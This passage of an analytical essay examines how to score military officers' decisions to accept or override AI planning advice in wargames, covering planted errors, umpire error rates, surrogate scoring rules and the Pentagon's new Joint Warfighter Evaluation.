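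Early results with people are discouraging. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten people answered 24 questions about future numbers of cities and technologies and amounts of gold. Their average error score was 0.171, where lower is better. Averaging their forecasts reduced the error to 0.154, still slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by giving every range of answers the same probability. The participants came from the general population, and Lee and colleagues present the pilot only as a check that people can do the task. Officers with some practice might do much better, but until they do, a trainer can't use such questions to teach them when to prefer their own judgement to an assistant's.

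Simulated worlds don't have to be games. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes four simulated societies with hidden causes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built to evaluate social science. A similar world could provide questions about how the people of an occupied town would react to a curfew.

### History in disguise

A designer who finds simulated worlds too artificial could take a river crossing from an old campaign, change the names and ask people to predict what the enemy did with his reserves. Green disguised real conflicts in this way for his role-plays, but had to exclude forecasts from people who recognised the case.

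Officers study military history, so they would recognise more cases than Green's students did. They would soon identify the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940, for example. Disguising a case more heavily makes its historical outcome less reliable as the answer. A designer could move the Sedan crossing to another continent and replace the dive-bombers with drones, but then nobody would know whether it would have succeeded.

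A language model's training data may also include the event. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,417 questions about past events, roughly 11% of them on international security and diplomacy. AI agents research the questions offline in a fixed collection of 15 million documents, so they can't look up what happened. The test is suitable only for models whose training data end before October 2025. The team found signs that outcomes had leaked into the training data of Opus 4.7, which run to January 2026, so they could not evaluate it on this test.

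An assistant whose training data covers the battle would give unusually good advice during the course, and officers would learn to trust it more than they should in a new war. Using a battle fought after the assistant was trained avoids this problem, but officers will have followed it in the news. A suitable case has to be too recent to appear in the training data and obscure enough that the officers don't know it, and most river crossings probably don't qualify.

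History also records the result of only the plan that was tried, so disguised historical cases are better for asking what the enemy did than which plan was best.

### When the key is an opinion

In a situational judgement test, people choose or rate possible responses to a described problem. The Marine Corps plans to include such tests in a new evaluation of colonels for promotion, according to Military Times. Similarly, a school solution is the answer that instructors have prepared for a planning exercise. In both cases the answer key exists before anyone plays, but it records what experts think.

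A designer might build such a key for the river crossing by asking nine experienced officers to choose a site and adopting the majority's choice. If each officer is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all learned the same doctrine and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and adding more officers won't help.

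The designer would probably drop any item on which the experts split five to four. This would make the answer key look more reliable, but it would remove the contestable questions, where officers most need practice. Any item on which everybody had learned the same wrong answer would stay in.

Allen and her co-authors found high agreement among raters of such tests, so people can apply a standard consistently. But the finding doesn't tell us how far another group of experts would have agreed with the standard itself, which matters more for a reliance score.

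A school solution is particularly risky for scoring reliance on an assistant that learned from the same manuals, because the solution is likely to share the assistant's errors. Writing the ruling down in advance does make scores consistent, though not necessarily correct, because the umpire can't change his mind between trainees or give in to a persuasive one.

### The firmer the answer, the narrower the question

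The bridge item has a firm answer because the designer kept removing things the officer would have had to judge. The terrain report gave exact widths, and the order ruled out overweight loads. The designer might also have to state that both banks are solid and that the enemy can't reach either site before dawn. By then the officer is mostly checking a number against a table rather than judging a plan. If the designer restores the enemy threat, the officer has to weigh one risk against another, and two competent experts could write different answer keys.

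Simulated worlds are a partial exception, because players have to judge their rivals' intentions and the computer can still supply the results. However, these worlds are less realistic. Lee and colleagues warn that Freeciv is simplified and that its computer-controlled opponents follow rules, so forecasting skill may not transfer to worlds with human-like opponents who adapt.

It still makes sense to start a course with planted errors. AI planners sometimes produce unworkable plans, so an officer who can catch one is useful. Failure is also informative, because an officer who had the bridging table and still sent tanks onto a class 50 bridge is unlikely to do better with advice about the enemy's intentions, where there is no table to consult. Catching the errors shows less, because an officer who reads carefully may still be a poor tactician.

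Trainers can also use planted errors to estimate the umpire's error rate, which they need to correct scores. They could mix 60 items with documented answers into the umpire's normal work. If the umpire gets three of them wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 14%. The rate for questions about the enemy is probably higher. If some of the 60 items contain mistakes the assistant actually made, trainers can also see how many of those mistakes the umpire repeats.

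### Does the skill carry over?

No published study seems to have tested whether practice on planted errors makes people better at judging open plans. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock discusses a related kind of training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. He thinks it carries over only modestly from one subject to another, so people should practise on judgements close to the ones they care about. He expects more to carry over if they also understand the principle behind the training. This is his opinion, and it doesn't concern planted errors.

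The Freeciv benchmarks offer some indirect evidence from AI models. Lee and colleagues asked nine models about facts in the turn-60 report and about the future. They scored yes-or-no questions by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.0018 on the facts, the second best of the nine, and 0.313 on the future, the worst. GPT-5.1 was the best forecaster at 0.220 but came seventh on the facts. All nine read the report almost perfectly, so their ranking on the facts doesn't mean much, but reading it that well didn't make them good at predicting what would happen next.

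Li and colleagues similarly found that models good at forecasting the normal course of a game were not consistently good at predicting the effect of a change, which is what an officer comparing two crossings needs to do. Most of them predicted the direction of the effect better than chance but judged its size poorly, and they altered their forecasts as much for edits chosen to be irrelevant as for relevant ones.

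Some evidence suggests that models that forecast well in a simulated world also tend to forecast well in the real one. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between forecasting scores in Freeciv and on real questions. General ability could explain this, since the Freeciv scores had a similar correlation (0.48) with a general index of AI capability. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, however, scores were more closely related to real-world forecasting than to general capability. Both results compare different models, so neither shows that practice in a game improves anyone's judgement outside it.

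Practice on planted errors could even do harm if it teaches officers that advice is sound whenever its figures are correct. A plan can have the right load class, the right distances and enough fuel, and still fail because the enemy's reserves are closer than anyone assumed.

A trainer could look for both effects by having one group of officers practise on planted errors while another spends the same time on ordinary planning exercises. Both groups would then decide whether to accept AI advice on open problems. Scoring those decisions also requires correct answers, and the difficulty of getting them is what led to the use of planted errors. A simulated world could supply the answers by playing out accepting and rejecting the advice many times, though a good result would show only that the skill carries over from documents to a game.

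## What can be scored when the ruling stays disputed?

An officer can't learn from planted errors how far to trust an assistant's prediction of where the enemy will send reserves. Umpires will keep disagreeing about such questions, so a trainer who scores them has to accept some wrong rulings but can keep certain kinds of error out of the score.

### Ruling on both crossings

If the officer accepts the advice and sends the brigade north, an umpire still has to rule on the southern crossing. Replaying the exercise is awkward because the players remember the first run. The trainer can instead write up the two crossings as separate moves and give them to the umpire in random order, without revealing which one the officer chose.

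This supplies the missing half of the comparison and cancels any error that affects both crossings equally. An umpire who is ten points too generous gives the northern crossing a 70% chance and the southern 50%, instead of 60% and 40%, but the difference is still 20 points. If the umpire overlooks mud on the northern bank, only the northern odds are wrong, and the error stays in the score. Nobody played the southern crossing, so its odds also leave out the enemy's response.

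Asking the umpire for odds removes the luck of the dice, and averaging several rulings on the same move removes much of the umpire's inconsistency. Suppose an umpire's odds for each site vary between rulings with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the true averages for the two sites differ by five points. Comparing one ruling per site would put the wrong site ahead 36% of the time, while comparing averages of nine rulings per site would reduce that to 14%. Extra rulings take little effort to get from an AI umpire, but averaging them can't remove a mistake that the umpire makes every time.

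### Blind panels and separate models

A panel reduces the errors peculiar to one umpire. When Epstein removed one of the four models from his panel and recalculated the median, 3.8% of results changed. Swapping the model behind a single semi-rigid umpire changed 7.9%. He cautions that losing one member of four is a smaller change than replacing the only umpire. The panel also did not set easier targets for players who claimed high odds (the correlation between claimed odds and difficulty was +0.09), so an officer would have gained little by sounding confident.

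Panel members should rule without seeing one another's odds, as in Mouat's method. They also shouldn't know what the assistant recommended or what the officer chose, because knowing either could bias their odds towards the decision they are supposed to test.

But the members all read the same briefing, and if it leaves out the spring floods, they may all approve the northern site. The trainer may not be able to detect this from the spread of their odds, since the spread didn't identify fragile rulings in Epstein's test. A British handbook on influence wargaming, which Epstein cites, recommends rotating the umpires and having a red team attack their rulings. The red team could look for facts missing from the briefing.

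The trainer should also keep the umpire's model separate from the adviser's, so that the adviser doesn't score its own advice. The Naval War College took a similar approach when it analyzed Global 21. Analysts fed game data to an AI system called MAGE, kept its findings apart from their own and then compared the two, according to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. Separate models can still learn the same mistake from the same field manual.

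### Estimating error rates from agreement

If several umpires rule on the same items, a trainer can estimate how often they are wrong without knowing any of the answers. Statisticians usually associate this idea with Dawid and Skene. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use a version with three equations. Let g be the share of the AI's advice that is good, a the chance that an umpire approves good advice, and b the chance that an umpire approves bad advice. Then

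p = ga + (1 − g)b,

q₂ = ga² + (1 − g)b²,

q₃ = ga³ + (1 − g)b³,

where p is the share of items that one umpire approves, q₂ the share that two umpires both approve, and q₃ the share that three all approve.

Suppose 80% of the advice is good, and the trainer finds that p is 78%, q₂ is 66.6% and q₃ is 58.86%. Dividing q₃ − pq₂ by q₂ − p² gives a + b, which here is 1.2. The first equation then gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, so the umpires reject 10% of the good advice and approve 30% of the bad. Liu and Chen prove that the trainer doesn't need to know g, only whether more than half of the advice is good.

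The method needs many items. Estimating the 30% figure this way would leave a margin of error of about 40 percentage points either way with 100 items, and about 13 points even with 1,000.

The squares and cubes in the equations are also valid only if the umpires' errors are unrelated. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 100 recommendations are bad, and three umpires all rule the same ten of those good but make no other errors. They agree on every item, so p, q₂ and q₃ are all 90%. The equations therefore imply that the umpires are never wrong and that 90 of the recommendations are good. A trainer would notice the problem only if they already knew that just 80 are good, because the equations would then put a at an impossible 117%.

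The assumption that umpires err independently can fail even if they never talk to one another. If they all find questions about the enemy's intentions harder than questions about bridges, they will tend to err on the same items. The trainer could estimate error rates separately for each kind of question, but would then need hundreds of items of each kind.

### Marks that allow for the umpire's errors

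Once the trainer knows the error rates, surrogate scoring rules can correct for them. Instead of 1 for a good decision and 0 for a bad one, the officer gets

[(1 − e′)S − eS′] / (1 − e − e′).

S is the officer's normal mark if the ruling is correct, and S′ is the mark if it is wrong. The umpire's error rate is e on items where this ruling would be correct and e′ on the others. Liu and Chen designed the rule for people who state probabilities, so that honest answers earn the best expected score, but the correction also works for simple marks. With the error rates of 10% and 30% from the example, the marks are:

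| The officer | Umpire rules the advice right | Umpire rules the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| accepts it | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| overrides it | −0.17 | 1.50 |

An officer who accepts ten good recommendations can expect nine marks of 1.17 and one of −0.50, for a total of ten. An officer who accepts ten bad ones can expect three marks of 1.17 and seven of −0.50, for a total of zero. The average is correct over many items, but single marks make poor feedback because a sound decision can earn −0.50. Over 50 items, a perfect officer's average would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points around 100%. The margin grows as the sum of the two error rates approaches 100%, where the rulings carry no information.

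Surrogate scoring can also handle errors that the umpire shares with the adviser. In the example with ten shared mistakes, the earlier correction for wrong rulings used one overall error rate and gave 100% to both the perfect officer and the officer who accepts everything. The surrogate rule uses separate umpire error rates for good advice (0%) and bad advice (50%), and correctly gives the perfect officer 100% and the other 80%. But the trainer has to know the 50% figure, which the agreement method would have estimated as zero. Mixing the assistant's documented mistakes into the umpire's work, as suggested earlier, could provide that figure.

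The correction fails if the officer and the umpire have the same blind spots. An officer who catches ten of the 20 mistakes has a true score of 90. The surrogate score is 110 if those are the ten that the umpire also recognises, and 70 if they are the other ten. Officers and umpires who learned the same doctrine could easily produce the score of 110.

*Replication Markets* (2020) tested surrogate scoring on people's confidence in scientific claims, including questions that nobody would settle. It says the remaining challenge is to find a stand-in for the truth with known error rates. It also warns that without verified answers, the project can't say much about whether it had found the best experts. A promotion board would want to know whether the scoring had found its best officers.

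### A ledger and a statement

Epstein proposes splitting the score between a mechanical ledger and an umpire. The ledger covers whatever a program can check, such as whether a player kept commitments or broke a constraint, and the umpire judges the rest. In the river example, the ledger could record whether the order met its deadline and whether the tanks were within the bridge's load class. The umpire would rule on how the enemy responded.

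The trainer would then publish how much of the score the umpire controls. If the umpire controls 15 of 100 points, a different umpire can change an officer's total by at most 15 points. Epstein notes that this could still reverse the ranking of two officers with close scores or push someone below a pass mark.

The umpire's share of the points can also mislead. If every officer gets full marks on the ledger, the umpire's 15 points decide the whole ranking. A designer can make the umpire's share look small by adding easy bookkeeping tasks, so it is more useful to measure how much of the difference between officers' scores comes from the umpire's points.

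Epstein also wants every AI-judged exercise to publish an adjudication statement that gives:

- the method, and how far the umpire may depart from the rules
- the exact model, its settings and the software around it
- the text of the scoring guide and the order of the items
- how often different umpires agree
- the umpire's share of the score or of its variation
- the size and result of any check by people
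- the number of rulings behind each conclusion
- how often the same umpire changes a ruling on a second run

He filled in the statement for his own experiment and included the gaps. That candour helps readers, although a statement doesn't correct any errors. For a reliance course, the statement also needs to list what the umpire and the adviser have in common.

### Dropping disputed items

A trainer could leave disputed rulings out of the score. Suppose a course has 60 questions about bridges and 40 about the enemy. Two officers each get 95% of the bridge questions right, but one gets 60% of the enemy questions right and the other 80%. Their overall scores are 81% and 89%. If the trainer drops the enemy questions because the umpires can't agree on them, both officers score 95%, and the course no longer measures the difference between them.

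Dropping disputed items also leaves in every error that nobody disputes, including those the whole panel shares with the assistant. If the trainer drops items only when officers complain, the score will be biased towards the items they accept. It would be better to decide which items to drop before seeing the officers' choices, and to publish the number dropped.

When the result is disputed, instructors can also score how the officer checked the advice. Software can record whether the officer chose a site before seeing the recommendation, opened the terrain report and compared the load class with the vehicle list. Scoring these steps doesn't require knowing what the enemy would have done. But officers who know that the course counts checks will open every document, and the log can't show whether they understood any of them.

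Someone therefore has to judge whether the checks were sensible. Asking about the mud was a good idea if the briefing mentioned a week of rain, but perhaps a waste of time if the bank was rock. This question is narrower than who would have won, and an umpire can answer it from what the officer knew at the time. The umpire should answer it before learning how the crossing went, because a failed crossing makes skipping any check look foolish. Competent judges may still disagree about how much checking is enough, particularly when the assistant is usually right and time is short.

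### The Joint Warfighter Evaluation

The US military is about to grade officers on scenarios of this kind. A memo of 28 May 2026 set up a team to develop an assessment of analysis, communication and decision-making for officers being considered for promotion to one-star rank, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon creates ‘Joint Warfighting Evaluation’ for general and admiral promotions*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the assessment, called the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, on 22 September.

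It has six versions. The details in the table come from internal documents that news organisations obtained. Military Times repeats Fox News's account of the five services' versions and says the Pentagon had not confirmed it at the time. A News repeats The Hill's account of the Joint Staff version.

| Version | Format | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Remote written assessment, then a digital wargame | About 900 |
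| Air Force | Two-hour online analysis, then a one-hour simulation | About 1,330 |
| Space Force | Similar to the Air Force's | About 125 |
| Navy | Three-hour written assessment, then a wargame of two to three hours at the Naval War College | About 308 |
| Marine Corps | Eight-hour remote evaluation with written work and situational judgement tests | Up to 175 |
| Joint Staff | Written analysis, then an in-person phase that uses AI | 50 to 60 |

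The first assessments should take place from February to June 2027, before promotion boards meet from July to September. The Pentagon hasn't decided how much the results will count and plans to study the first round before deciding. Stuart Scheller, the adviser leading the effort, says performance reports will remain the "bedrock" of promotion decisions.

The Marine Corps has said the most about who will judge. Its officers will play a senior commander in a campaign against an equally strong enemy and submit written products and decisions. *Marine Corps plans new warfighter test for future generals* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a hand-picked board of experts from Marine Corps University, chaired by a general, will evaluate the work. In the version held at a war college, evaluators watch officers respond to an opposing force.

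Hegseth called the evaluation "an objective equalizer" in the announcement that RedState's *New Pentagon Test* (2026) reprints. The general in charge of Marine Corps training called it "an objective data point". Testing officers on the same scenario is a more equal comparison than using career records from different jobs, but a board's marks for a written plan are still expert opinions, and another competent board could give different ones. In some versions an AI-controlled enemy responds to each officer's moves, so officers who start with the same problem may soon face different ones.

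None of these accounts mentions a score for accepting or overriding AI advice. In them, AI plays the enemy or is part of the testing platform. So an officer could do well in the evaluation without showing whether they can recognise bad AI advice.

### Mindgame and DASH

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, which runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, also uses AI as an opponent. Players fight a drone-swarm scenario and a battle between carrier groups in Command Professional Edition, a commercial simulation. The company Strategy Robot built the opponent. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that the top performers will win unspecified prizes.

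The organisers rank players by the average of their five best scores and require at least five games in each scenario, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026). This rewards people who play more. If a player's score were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, five games would give an expected average of 50. With 20 games, the best five would average about 86, without any improvement in skill. Real scores probably vary less, but the bias would still favour people who play more. It is harmless in a voluntary contest but would be unfair if the ranking went into a promotion file.

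Mindgame also has a language model that discusses completed games with players and points out their weaknesses. Players have to decide whether to believe this AI advice, but the published rules don't score those decisions.

The Air Force's DASH experiments, which produced the 97% viability figure, come closer to measuring reliance because people work on the same planning problems as AI tools. The reported figures compare how quickly people and AI produced plans and how many of the plans could work. They don't show how often officers accepted workable AI plans and rejected unworkable ones. A later experiment could record those choices and have a separate team check each plan's fuel and aircraft without knowing who made it. Researchers could then score reliance by whether the plans were viable, but not by whether they were better than the alternatives.

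### Discussion or promotion

Most wargames end in an after-action review, where participants discuss what happened and why. A ruling can support that discussion without being right, as long as it is plausible, comes with a reason and is open to challenge. If the umpire says the northern crossing failed in the mud, the officer can explain why the bank seemed firm, and both can discuss which report would have shown whether it was.

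The Marine Corps uses AI this way in its sergeants' course at Quantico, which added a modified version of the video game Call of Duty in January 2026. After each mission, a language model writes questions for the team's review. The project's lead researcher says in Military Times' *Inside the Marine Corps’ Call of Duty training experiment* (2026) that the model's purpose is to make Marines reflect. A question such as "What could have told you the building was surrounded?" can be useful whether or not the game was realistic.

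Players can still learn the wrong lesson from discussion. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though he couldn't trace the rule to a published source. Players may accept a mistaken explanation just as readily, so a facilitator should tell them which rulings another umpire might have made differently.

A score that affects a career needs much more: many items, a measured error rate for the rulings, an umpire independent of the adviser, and a record that lets someone else review the ruling. The officer can't contest a score on file, and the board that reads it didn't see the game. Suppose two officers make the right reliance decision 90% and 70% of the time, and each gets nine scored items. If every ruling is correct, the weaker officer will outscore the better one about 8% of the time. If 15% of rulings are wrong at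 random, this rises to about 18%.

The boundary between the two uses is already shifting. On 9 November 2026 Hegseth told the Naval War College that competitive AI-assisted wargames and high-stress decision scenarios would become the "centerpiece of senior officer evaluation" at the war colleges, replacing long written theses. He also said that the colleges' final games would feed directly into the new joint warfighter exercises and evaluations (speech quoted in RedState, *Hegseth to Unveil 33 New Directives to Overhaul America's Military War Colleges*, 2026).

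ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education Reforms* reports that the accompanying memorandum requires comprehensive exams or final wargames that count substantially towards grades. RTTNews' *Secretary Of War Orders Sweeping Reforms Of US Military Education* (2026) describes this as replacing "subjective seminar grading". But unless the games use only questions with firm answers, umpires will make many of the subjective judgments that seminar leaders made before.

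ExecutiveGov reports that the department also plans common standards for what war-college graduates should know about AI. If those standards include judging AI advice, the rulings in a college wargame could determine both a student's grade for relying on AI and part of the evidence for promotion.
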